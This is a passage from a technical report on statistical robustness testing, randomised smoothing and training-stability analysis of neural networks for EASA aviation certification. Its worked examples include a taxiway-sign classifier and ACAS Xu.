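where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. Five failures in 1,000 trials give an observed rate of 0.5%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 1.05%. The test has therefore not shown that the network meets a limit of 1%. With four failures the bound would be 0.91%, and the network would pass.

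The applicant should fix the number of trials in advance or use a statistical method that allows for repeated looks at the data. Extending the test only after a disappointing result gives a bad network more than a 5% chance of passing. For example, a tester who had just missed the limit could run another 50 trials and pass the network if the total was five failures in 1,050.

The number of trials also has to be large enough that a good network is likely to pass. A network with a true failure probability of 0.5%, half the allowed maximum, would pass the 1,000-trial test only about 44% of the time. With 10,000 trials, it would almost always pass.

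### Multilevel splitting

Ordinary sampling spends nearly all its trials on perturbations that come nowhere near a failure. Multilevel splitting, a technique from 1951, turns one rare event into a chain of more common ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that researchers have also used it to estimate how often autonomous driving software fails. The tester sets a series of falling margins L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K = 0 and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each one to the next:

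p = Pr[m ≤ L₁] · Pr[m ≤ L₂ given m ≤ L₁] · … · Pr[m ≤ 0 given m ≤ L_(K−1)]

Nine steps with a probability of one in ten make one in a billion. Webb and colleagues adapted a version that chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N random perturbations and calculate the margin for each.
2. Set the next level so that the worst tenth of the samples reach it.
3. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are N samples again.
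4. Move each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that would lift its margin back above the level. The rules for accepting steps keep the copies distributed like the original noise within the remaining region.
5. Repeat until the level reaches zero, or until the running estimate falls below a preset minimum and the program reports zero.

They tested splitting on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A formal verifier had already shown that 172 of the properties could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, while ordinary sampling missed 8 of them even with 10 billion samples per property. A typical run took 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with ordinary sampling.

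The main weakness is step 4. If the copies don't move far enough from their ancestors, they explore only part of the region, which biases the estimate. Images with more pixels needed more moves for the same accuracy. The method also relies on the margin shrinking as samples approach a failure. If the only failures lie in a small pocket surrounded by inputs with large margins, the early levels discard the samples nearest to it.

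Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned splitting into a pass-or-fail test. Their program keeps as few as two samples. In each round it removes the one furthest from failure and replaces it with a moved copy of another. The network fails if all the samples become failures within a set number of rounds, and otherwise passes. The number of rounds limits the chance of passing a network whose failure probability exceeds a critical value.

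For a critical value of 10⁻¹⁰ and a 1% risk of error, two samples need at most 64 rounds. With 50 moves per round, that is about 3,200 runs of the network, compared with 46 billion ordinary trials. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so even very small probabilities are practical to test. On ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the test took an average of 34 seconds per image with noise of up to 0.02 per pixel value and a critical value of 10⁻¹⁵. Of 100 correctly classified images, 81 passed, but only 59 did when the noise could reach 0.06.

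The 1% risk depends on each moved copy being effectively a fresh independent sample, and the results on ACAS Xu cast some doubt on this. Tit and colleagues compared their test with a complete verifier on 225 network-property pairs. With a critical value of 10⁻⁵⁰, the test passed 9 of the 112 cases that the verifier had rejected. They concluded that the critical value was still too high. But these networks have only five inputs, so a compact region containing 10⁻⁵⁰ of the volume would span about 10⁻¹⁰ of each input's range, which is finer than 32-bit arithmetic can resolve. It seems at least as likely that the samples never reached the failures. Ten repeated runs gave identical decisions, but this doesn't rule out a weakness shared by all the runs.

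In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, the same three researchers use the network's gradients to guide the sampling, which requires access to the weights. The ISO draft describes both splitting and the pass-or-fail test. It notes that such methods are not sound, although they can explore the whole input space and supply counterexamples. It also requires the applicant to set the critical probability before the assessment.

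### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random noise to obtain a guarantee against the worst case. It replaces the original classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image, g adds many random noise patterns with standard deviation σ, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for this procedure. If f gives the leading answer with probability p_A, and p_A is more than one half, then g's decision stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 length below

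R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Here Φ⁻¹(p_A) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p_A. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

The guarantee works because moving the image slightly also moves its cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. Even in the worst case, where all the wrong answers lie in the direction of the move, the leading answer's share after a move of length r is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. This share stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

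Nobody can calculate p_A exactly, so the tester replaces it with a lower binomial confidence bound. This limits the radius even when all noisy copies receive the same answer. With 1,000 copies, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.9931 and the radius is 2.46σ. Using 100,000 copies increases the radius to 3.81σ, a gain of only about 55% for 100 times the computation. The 0.1% risk of error applies to each image, so on average up to two in 2,000 such certificates could be wrong.

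Smoothing works for large networks of any type. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a typical colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by only about a third of one brightness level. The certificate also covers perturbations of the same length concentrated in a few pixels.

For the taxiway signs, typical sensor noise has an L2 length of 1.28. Certifying a radius of that size with 100,000 copies requires a σ of at least 0.34, which is 17 times that of the sensor noise and more than the contrast of the hazy sign described earlier. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), smoothing usually requires developers to train the network on noisy images, which lowers its accuracy on clean ones.

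The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, so the applicant would have to install g on the aircraft. Testing f alone, or certifying g but installing f, would not support the claim. Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) cites about 110 seconds per image on one graphics card for the original method, and lists ways to reduce this, such as stopping early or using fewer samples for easy images.

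*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) goes further and cuts the runs per image from 2,000 to 51. Fifty runs determine the answer, and one more estimates whether the full procedure would have certified it. The resulting guarantee is weaker because it limits the error rate across images rather than for each image. Even 50 runs per frame would mean 500 per second for the taxiway camera.

Sampling can also tighten the bounds that a verifier propagates through a network. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports certified perturbations up to 2.26 times as large as those from randomised smoothing, with at least 99% confidence. The guarantee applies to the original network, but it is probabilistic and so does not prove robustness.

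### RoMA and DEM

Researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem have developed a series of statistical methods with aerospace certification in mind. The first, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), estimates the probability that a random perturbation causes a misclassification (Levy and Katz, 2021).

RoMA draws random perturbations of an image and, for each one, records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong class. It then tests whether these values follow a normal distribution. If they don't, it rescales them with the Box–Cox transformation and tests again. It uses the fitted normal curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong class would exceed a chosen limit.

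RoMA uses the fitted curve to estimate probabilities far smaller than one over the number of samples. Its main weakness is that a test on the samples gives very little evidence about whether the curve is right for such rare events. The largest of 1,000 normal values usually lies a little over three standard deviations above the mean, but a value with a one-in-a-billion chance of being exceeded lies six above it.

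A later extension, gRoMA, applies RoMA to randomly chosen images of one class and averages the results. It uses only images that the network classifies correctly, so the applicant has to measure errors on unperturbed images separately.

In *DEM* (2024), Katz, Levy and colleagues moved the check into operation with the DNN Enable Monitor (DEM), which examines each output as the network produces it. DEM creates random perturbations of the current image (1,000 in the experiments) and counts how many receive the same answer. If the count is above a threshold for that class, DEM accepts the output. Otherwise, it refers the case to a person. The idea is that an image altered by an attacker usually lies in a small region of misclassified inputs, so many of the perturbed copies receive a different answer.

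The team tested DEM with two networks on CIFAR-10, using attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range. The results for three classes with the ResNet network show how much performance varied:

| Class | Genuine images accepted | Attacked images caught |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | 99% | 99% |
| Ship | 88% | 96% |
| Cat | 51% | 91% |

Across all classes and both networks, DEM caught 86% to 99% of the attacked images, compared with 30% to 57% for an earlier detector. It also referred up to half of the genuine images in a class to a person, which would be a heavy workload in a cockpit. The paper says the success rates for some classes are high enough for aerospace requirements, but that the results as a whole do not meet certification standards. Even the claim about some classes is hard to support with samples of this size. The frog class had 452 attacked images, and catching all of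 them would have shown only that the miss rate was below about 0.7%, at 95% confidence.

The team removed all images that the networks misclassified without an attack, so the experiment does not show whether DEM would catch ordinary mistakes. With a taxiway camera, such mistakes are much more likely than attacks.

### "Bounding the Black Box"

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose using RoMA and gRoMA to certify high-risk AI systems in general. Their process is modeled on aviation and has two stages. First, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of perturbations. The developer then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure probability and receives a certificate if the bound is within the limit. An independent laboratory could repeat the test without access to the weights.

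Separating the stages prevents a developer from adjusting the limit after seeing the results. The certificate covers only random disturbances within the stated range, not attacks or out-of-distribution inputs. The developer has to repeat the test after a material update.

The worked example is a car's emergency braking camera with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. Levy and Perl divide this limit among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs:

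Σ wᵢ · Pr[failure given disturbance i] ≤ 10⁻⁹

The example describes the procedure but includes no measurements from such a camera. It also compares a probability per image with a limit per hour without converting one into the other. Setting the permitted probability is a separate task for the safety assessment.

The sample sizes are a bigger obstacle. gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the difference between an average of n values from 0 to 1 and the true mean:

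upper bound = observed average + √(ln(1/d) / 2n)

For five failures in 1,000 trials, the inequality gives an upper bound of 4.4% at 95% confidence, compared with 1.05% from the exact binomial bound. To get below 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, gRoMA would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images even if every estimated failure probability were zero. At 10 frames per second, that is about 7 billion years of video. Using one perturbation per image and the exact bound would reduce the requirement to 4.6 billion images, which is still impractical. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and might force developers to abandon systems that are safe enough, but they do not calculate how many images it would require.

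The evidence cited for RoMA includes a comparison with exact calculations on ACAS Xu networks. RoMA's estimates differed from the true probabilities by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a second comparison, on typing errors in text, RoMA estimated a robustness of 94.44%, and the true figure was 94.61%. Accuracy to within a percentage point is useful for comparing networks but too coarse to distinguish a failure probability of one in a thousand from one in a billion.

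The text data in that comparison did not follow a normal distribution, and Levy and Perl accept that RoMA's formal guarantee then fails. They suggest, among other remedies, narrowing the range of perturbations until the data pass the normality test and marking the excluded perturbations as uncertified. For an aviation applicant, this would conflict with EASA's requirement that perturbations represent the operational design domain (ODD), unless other evidence covered the excluded perturbations.

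### The assumed distribution and independent samples

These estimates hold only for the distribution the tester chose, and small errors in that choice can matter more than the number of trials. If normally distributed noise has to reach six standard deviations to change a decision, the failure probability is about one in a billion. If the real standard deviation is 10% larger than assumed, the probability is 25 times as high, and if it is 20% larger, nearly 300 times as high.

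An applicant can respond by measuring the noise and adding a safety margin. In the taxiway example, engineers measured 1.6% and specified 2%. A decision that fails at six standard deviations of the specified noise fails at 7.5 standard deviations of the measured noise, which is about 30,000 times less likely. The margin only helps if the noise has the assumed form. Noise that shifts whole rows of pixels together can have the same strength in each pixel as the assumed noise but affect the network very differently.

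In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search a set of perturbation distributions for the one that causes the most failures, rather than assuming a single distribution. They tested a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10, using only images that it classified correctly. They then changed each pixel value by up to 16/255 and measured the share of perturbed images that the network still classified correctly.

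| Perturbation | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.3% |
| Worst distribution found | 76.3% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% |

The failure rate under the worst distribution found was more than eight times the rate under uniform noise. For smaller changes of up to 4/255, the gap was much narrower, 96.8% against 99.7%. The applicant still has to decide which distributions to allow, because allowing every possible distribution turns the measure back into a worst-case one.

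The search can also miss the worst distribution. In theory, allowing the noise to depend on the image can only lower the result. In one comparison the result rose from 73% to 84%, so the search had missed the worst distribution. The method is good for discovering that a noise assumption is too optimistic, but its result is not a guaranteed lower limit.

Computer-generated noise can easily be made independent from one trial to the next, but recorded frames usually aren't independent. Suppose 3,000 frames without an error come from driving past 75 different signs, with 40 frames of each. Treating the frames as independent gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure probability. If all 40 frames of a sign tend to succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 75 trials, and the bound is 3.9%. The applicant should therefore count encounters with signs and choose the signs at random from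 the ODD, or use a statistical method that accounts for the grouping.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, base a test for the whole data distribution on the tower law of probability. By this law, the average failure probability across images equals the probability that a random image fails under a random perturbation. A tester can therefore draw a new image and perturbation for each trial and apply the exact binomial bound directly. For certification, though, the average doesn't show how failures are spread across images. An average of 0.1% could mean that every sign is misread one time in a thousand, or that one sign in a thousand is misread every time. In the second case, pilots would get the same wrong reading every time they visited the airport with that sign, so the applicant should also report the results for the worst images.

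## Measuring the effect of changes in training

LM-11 requires the applicant to find out how different the network would have been if the data, random seed or training settings had changed slightly. Flip rates, certified radii and failure probabilities do not measure this because they describe a single trained network. Learning theory offers guarantees about the size of such differences, but they are usually too loose to be useful for deep networks. It is more practical to retrain the network many times and compare the results.

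### What can vary in training

EASA names six possible sources of instability. For the taxiway-sign network, the applicant might test them as follows:

| Source | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Replaced data points | Swap 1% of the training images for new ones |
| Noise | Add slight sensor noise to the training images |
| Labelling errors | Label some "A with a left arrow" signs as "A" |
| Random initialisation | Start from different random weights |
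| Optimisation method | Use a different variant of the training algorithm |
| Hyperparameter tuning | Repeat the search for the best training settings |

Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. The random seed is a number that determines every "random" choice in a run, including the starting weights and the order of the images.

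Training can greatly magnify small differences. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that changing a single bit in the starting weights produced a very different network. An applicant therefore can't expect the weights to stay nearly identical after a small change in training. Different weights can still produce almost the same outputs, so the applicant should compare outputs.

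LM-11 requires only an analysis. Any limit on the variation must come from the acceptable levels the applicant set under LM-02.

### Reproducibility and generalisation

Under LM-07, the applicant must provide evidence that the training process is reproducible. Running the same program twice with the same seed may produce an identical network, which helps with keeping records and tracing faults. But this doesn't test stability, because nothing changed between the runs.

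EASA links reproducibility to variance, the extent to which trained models differ when their training data differ. It advises applicants to choose a model family complex enough for the task but not so complex that variance becomes high. It suggests estimating variance by resampling the data, so the same retraining runs can be used for both LM-07 and LM-11.

For LM-08, EASA measures the variance of the selected model by the variance of the error on the training data, which could mislead an applicant. If 20 networks all fit their training images almost perfectly, this variance is close to zero, however much the networks differ on new images. The applicant should also calculate it on images the networks haven't seen.

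LM-04 requires generalisation bounds. The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error on its training data and its expected error on new data from the same distribution. A bound states that the gap is smaller than some ε with probability at least 1 − δ. One of EASA's examples uses the VC dimension d, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way:

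gap < √((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of training examples. With d = 10,000, which is low for a modern network, and 100,000 images, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.55. Reducing it to 0.02 would take about 270 million images. EASA accordingly finds that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

The VC bound is loose because it covers every network the architecture could represent. A stability bound depends on how much the trained network changes when the training data changes.

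### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, defined a learning algorithm A as uniformly stable with constant β if removing one training example never changes the loss on any example by more than β:

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S without example i), z)| ≤ β

for every training set S, every i and every example z. A(S) is the model trained on S, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong its output is. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2β.

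If no single example has much influence, the model should do about as well on a new example as on one it was trained on. Bousquet and Elisseeff turned this idea into a bound. For n independent examples and a loss between 0 and M, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true loss ≤ training loss + 2β + (4nβ + M) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Suppose n = 100,000, β = 1/n, M = 1 and the confidence is 95%, so that δ = 0.05:

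1. 2β is 0.00002.
2. 4nβ + M is 4 + 1 = 5.
3. √(ln 20 / 200,000) is 0.00387.
4. The gap is at most 0.00002 + 5 × 0.00387, or about 0.019.

The examples have to be independent, so a cautious applicant would again count encounters with signs, not frames. If the 100,000 images come from 2,500 encounters, n is 2,500. With β = 1/2,500, the bound rises to 0.12.

A held-out test set gives a similar guarantee more easily. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 4,000 independent test images are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the true loss exceeds the test loss by at most 0.019. This bound requires no assumption about the training algorithm. EASA also suggests bounds from the testing phase as an interim solution, but the applicant then needs a large test set in addition to the training set.

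### When the bound says nothing

The result of 0.019 depends on β shrinking as fast as 1/n. The table shows the bound on the gap for other values, again with a loss of at most 1 and 95% confidence:

| Stability constant β | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 0.061 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| 1/√n | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 4.9 | 15.5 | 49.0 |

The loss can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 contains no information. If β stays at 0.01, more data makes the bound worse, because the term 4nβ grows faster than the square root shrinks. With 100,000 examples, β has to be below about 0.00064 for the bound to be informative.

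*Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) also notes that the 2002 bound is not meaningful in many common settings where β is 1/√n or larger. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, largely removed this problem by replacing an extra factor of √n with logarithms. With their result, a β of 1/√n gives a gap that shrinks as the data grow, but a constant β still gives no useful bound.

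Classifiers also cause difficulty, because if the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, β can only be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the algorithm ignores its data. For classifiers with two classes, Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore used a smoother loss, which also penalises correct answers whose score lies within a margin γ of the decision boundary. In the bound, β then becomes the largest change in the score divided by γ. If removing an image changes the score by at most 1/100,000 and γ is 0.1, the bound rises from 0.019 to 0.16.

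Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that β shrinks as 1/n for several older methods that penalize complexity, such as support vector machines. They also concluded that an algorithm must make a significant number of training errors to be stable by their definition. Deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so they are poor candidates for this kind of guarantee.

### Stochastic gradient descent

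Most developers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent or a variant of it. In each step, the algorithm picks a training example or a small batch at random and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on it. The 2002 theory covers only algorithms without randomness. Later work, such as *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025), averages the loss over the random choices before comparing two training sets.

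Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train Faster, Generalize Better*, compared two runs of SGD on data sets that differ in one example. Both runs make the same random picks, so in most steps they use the same example. If the loss is convex, meaning that as a function of the weights it has the shape of a bowl, and the steps are small enough, such a step never moves the two sets of weights further apart. They separate only when SGD picks the example that differs, which happens once in n steps on average. This gives

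β ≤ (2L²/n) · (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)

where η_t is the size of step t, T the number of steps and L a limit on the steepness of the loss. With L = 1, 100,000 examples and a step size of 0.01, β is at most 0.02 after one pass through the data and 0.2 after ten. Longer training therefore weakens the guarantee.

These values also limit the average gap over all possible training sets. An applicant has only one training set and would therefore prefer a limit that holds with a stated confidence. Putting β = 0.02 into the 2002 formula gives a limit of 31, which is too large to be useful.

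The choice of optimiser also affects stability. Many developers add momentum, which makes each step partly continue the previous ones. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, proved that SGD with momentum stays stable on average for smooth convex problems. Momentum may worsen their bound by a factor of order 1/(1 − μ)^(3/2), where μ is the momentum setting, which is about 32 at the common value of 0.9. Their measure is weaker than uniform stability because it limits the average squared distance between the weights, not the worst change in loss. They also cite an earlier proof that the uniform stability of Nesterov's accelerated method can worsen exponentially with the number of steps.

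### How far the theory reaches for deep networks

Because the loss of a deep network is not convex, even a step on the same example can increase the distance between the two runs, by a factor of up to 1 + kη_t. Here η_t is the step size and k is an upper limit on how quickly the slope of the loss changes. As Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, these factors multiply to roughly exp(k · Σ η_t). With k = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, their product after 10,000 steps is about 10⁴³.

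Earlier proofs avoided this explosion by requiring the step size to shrink in proportion to 1/t, so a step size that starts at 0.1 would be one millionth after 100,000 steps. According to Ma and colleagues, developers rarely use such a schedule because training becomes too slow.

Ma and colleagues relaxed the requirement to 1/√t, which allows a step size of about 0.0003 at the same point. Their proof applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Many ReLU networks can have this form. Rescaling the weights doesn't change the decision, so only their direction matters, and the direction can change much more slowly than the weights.

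The result still depends on several assumptions. The main theorem applies to two-class problems in which some labels are wrong, and it limits the gap only on average over training sets. It also requires the training loss to stay above half the lowest loss that any such network could achieve on new data, which excludes networks that memorise their wrongly labelled examples. The taxiway-sign network has 21 classes and might well memorise some of its labels.

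The 2025 work on stochastic Gauss-Newton proves stability-based bounds for deep networks, but for a different training algorithm from the one most developers use. The MLEAP project's experiments with several kinds of generalisation bound showed that the bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. According to the project's report, published by EASA, some measures based on the size of the weights also improve as generalisation gets worse. For a deep vision network, an applicant would do better to cite these theorems as background and rely on experiments for LM-11.

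### A retraining protocol

The MLEAP report rates statistical methods as suitable for assessing the stability of a training algorithm. It considers formal methods unsuitable because the algorithm is probably still too large for them. A statistical assessment could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the complete training recipe, including the data preparation, the tuning procedure and the rule for when to stop. Set the acceptable levels before looking at any results.
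2. Train 20 networks that differ only in the random seed. Their spread is the baseline.
3. Retrain on changed data. A bootstrap sample draws n examples from the original n with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of them. With ten folds, each network trains without a different tenth of the data.
4. Inject label errors, first at the rate that an audit of the labels found and then at several times that rate. They should resemble real mistakes, such as a missed arrow.
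5. Repeat the tuning, and vary the main settings slightly around their chosen values.
6. Run every network on the same held-out images, with and without the perturbations from the specification.

The resampling should leave out whole signs or airports rather than individual frames, because removing one of a sign's 40 frames hardly changes the training data.

Measuring the effect of changes in the data requires a baseline of networks trained on the same data with different seeds, because any change to the data also changes the random course of training. Suppose the accuracy of the baseline networks has a standard deviation of 0.20 percentage points, and this rises to 0.25 when the data vary too. If the two effects are independent, the data alone contribute a standard deviation of √(0.25² − 0.20²), or 0.15 points.

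A handful of runs is too few to measure the spread. With five networks and normally distributed scores, the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one, at 95% confidence. With 20 networks, the range narrows to between 0.76 and 1.46 times. If all 20 meet the acceptable levels, the applicant can be 95% confident that at least 86% of the networks from this recipe would meet them. Raising that 86% to 95% takes 59 networks without a failure. Training that many is affordable for a small sign classifier but could be expensive for a large detector.

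### What to report

The applicant should report the mean, the standard deviation and the worst value of each score. Similar scores can hide large differences, however, so the applicant also needs the disagreement between the networks:

D = (inputs with argmax f₁(x) ≠ argmax f₂(x)) / (all inputs tested)

Here f₁ and f₂ are two retrained networks, and 20 networks give 190 pairs to average. As with the flip rate, D lies between the difference and the sum of the two error rates. Two networks that are each 97% accurate can therefore disagree on between 0% of the inputs, if they make exactly the same errors, and 6%, if they misclassify entirely different signs.

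Like the flip rate, disagreement requires no labels. Whenever two networks disagree, at least one is wrong. If they disagree on 6% of the sign images from a new airport, at least one of them misreads 3% or more of those images. Agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right, because networks trained on similar data tend to share mistakes.

The robustness metrics can also vary between retrained networks, so the applicant should measure the flip rate, accuracy under attack and any certified accuracy for each one. If the chosen network has a flip rate of 1% and the other 19 range from 1% to 8%, its good result may be due to a lucky seed. This is less likely if the others range from 0.9% to 1.1%.

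### Experiments with random seeds

Models with similar test scores can behave differently on other inputs. *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2020) describes training the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On pairs in which the subject and object had changed places, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. In one such pair, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

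*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports a milder version of this effect in 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers trained on ImageNet with different seeds. Accuracy on normal test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On strongly pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 networks would be about ten points apart on those images. For brighter images, the standard deviation was 0.3 points, so a small spread under one perturbation is weak evidence of a small spread under another.

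The same work includes a medical example closer to the problem of an aircraft camera. Networks detected eye disease about equally well on images from types of camera in the training data, but their performance differed more on images from a type missing from that data.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (Jordan, 2024) attributes most of the variation in ordinary test scores to the limited number of test images. One network happens to do well on the particular images in the set, but on a much larger set the differences between networks nearly disappear. An applicant therefore need not worry much about a spread of a few tenths of a point under nominal conditions. The large differences in the other experiments arose under conditions that the training data did not represent, and LM-13 requires the applicant to test those conditions.

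### Why retraining matters if only one network flies

An applicant could object that failures among the 19 other networks don't make the chosen one any less safe if it passes its own stability and robustness tests. EASA approves one network with fixed weights, and the others will never be deployed. The draft rules keep the restriction to fixed weights, and EASA, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, describes the rules as "preventing adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems".

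For the conditions that tests cover, direct measurements of the chosen network are better evidence about it than measurements of other networks. But tests can't cover every condition. If 20 networks have the same test score but behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, the score gives no reason to expect the chosen network to be one of the better ones. The spread in the networks' results under the shifts that the applicant tested gives a rough idea of how much could depend on luck under shifts that the applicant didn't test.

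Choosing the best of several networks by their test scores also distorts the evidence. Suppose the test scores of 20 equally good networks differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The best score will be almost 0.4 points too high on average. The applicant should select the network on validation data and measure it on a test set not used for that choice. EASA also warns that going back to change the data or training settings may invalidate the test set.

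The manufacturer will also probably retrain the network eventually, for example after adding images from new airports. The previous results give some indication of what to expect from the new network if the training process is stable, but little if it isn't.

Learning assurance relies partly on evidence about the training process, and that evidence supports the finished network only if the process reliably produces good networks. A large spread between the trained networks may mean that some signs have too few examples or that the labels contradict one another. The images on which the networks disagree are a good place to look for the cause.

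A small spread between trained networks doesn't rule out errors they all share. Twenty networks trained only on clean signs may all misread dirty ones in the same way. LM-11 results should therefore count as supporting evidence, which can reveal a weak training process but can't replace tests of the network that will fly.

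## Setting the acceptable levels

A flip rate of 1% can only be judged against a limit, which has to be set separately from the metric. A reasonable limit depends on what a wrong output would do to the aircraft and how much of that damage the rest of the system would prevent.

### Who sets the levels, and when

EASA lets the applicant set the levels. The applicant records them in the planning documents before training, and from then on they are requirements. Under LM-10, the applicant tests the trained network against them. Under LM-09, the applicant uses the final performance on the test data to revisit the safety assessment. If the safety engineers assumed one misread sign in 10,000 and the network misreads five in 10,000 during testing, they have to revise their analysis or reject the network.

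The people who train the network are badly placed to choose the limits alone, because they know what it can achieve but not what the aircraft can tolerate. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) calls for customers, safety engineers, AI engineers and the regulator's representatives to agree on the foreseeable operating conditions, because engineers need these to set error tolerances. Its example is a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the work, but it is not FAA policy.

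Under the draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3, developers should set thresholds at the inception stage, when they specify the system's robustness objectives. If they do not, the draft requires them to define thresholds during design and development, based on a baseline measurement. They must later apply the same thresholds to data from service, so a lenient initial threshold also weakens the monitoring.

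### The threshold rules in the ISO draft

The draft has a rule for each of the three kinds of metric that can support an absolute pass or fail:

| Metric | What the developer fixes in advance | The network counts as robust if |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The largest acceptable difference between the scores on normal and disturbed data | The measured drop is lower |
| Failure rate | The largest acceptable share of failed test cases | The measured rate is lower |
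| Violation probability | A critical probability of breaking the robustness property | The probability is lower |

In each case, the developer must base the threshold on the task, the domain, the use case and its context, existing knowledge and good practice. That list is broad enough to justify almost any threshold. It leaves out acceptable risk, and the draft gives no threshold values.

The first two rules also apply the threshold to the measured value and don't require a confidence bound. A network that passes 50 out of 50 tests therefore meets a 1% limit on the failure rate, although the upper bound at 95% confidence is 5.8%. An applicant can avoid this by stating in its plan that the upper bound must be below the limit.

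The standard is apparently still a draft. ISO lists it as under development with voting closed, a stage the Serbian standards institute dates to 28 April 2026, and a European standards directory lists the draft as ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3. The rules may change before publication, so an applicant who relies on them should name the version.

### Four ways to reach a number

The most defensible starting point is the system safety assessment. Engineers list the ways in which each function can fail, classify the effects and assign each class a maximum probability. The usual scheme for large aeroplanes is:

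| Worst effect of the failure | Maximum average probability per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A |

Paul and colleagues use this method for their runway system. A limit derived this way is directly connected to harm, and a reviewer can check each step. But the scheme applies to aircraft functions, and converting a probability per flight hour into a limit for a network requires several assumptions.

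Comparing the network with whatever it replaces is easier to explain. This works best when the predecessor is software that gives a definite answer. For ACAS Xu, the MLEAP project's stated objective was a network that fits the original lookup tables completely, which a tester can check entry by entry. Comparing a network with people is harder. Suppose pilots misread one in 500 cropped sign images and the network misreads one in 1,000. The network has the lower error rate, but pilots on a real taxiway also use their chart and the controller's instructions. Different pilots also make different mistakes, whereas every aircraft in the fleet would carry the same network and could misread the same sign.

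A measured baseline shows what performance is achievable, which prevents the applicant from promising a level that no network can reach, but it does not show what is safe. In the MLEAP tests, average precision for dents in ambient light was 54.5%, and a threshold based on that result would have approved a detector that performs poorly. Baselines are more useful for learning-algorithm stability under LM-11, because the acceptable difference between 20 retrained networks is hard to derive from any hazard.

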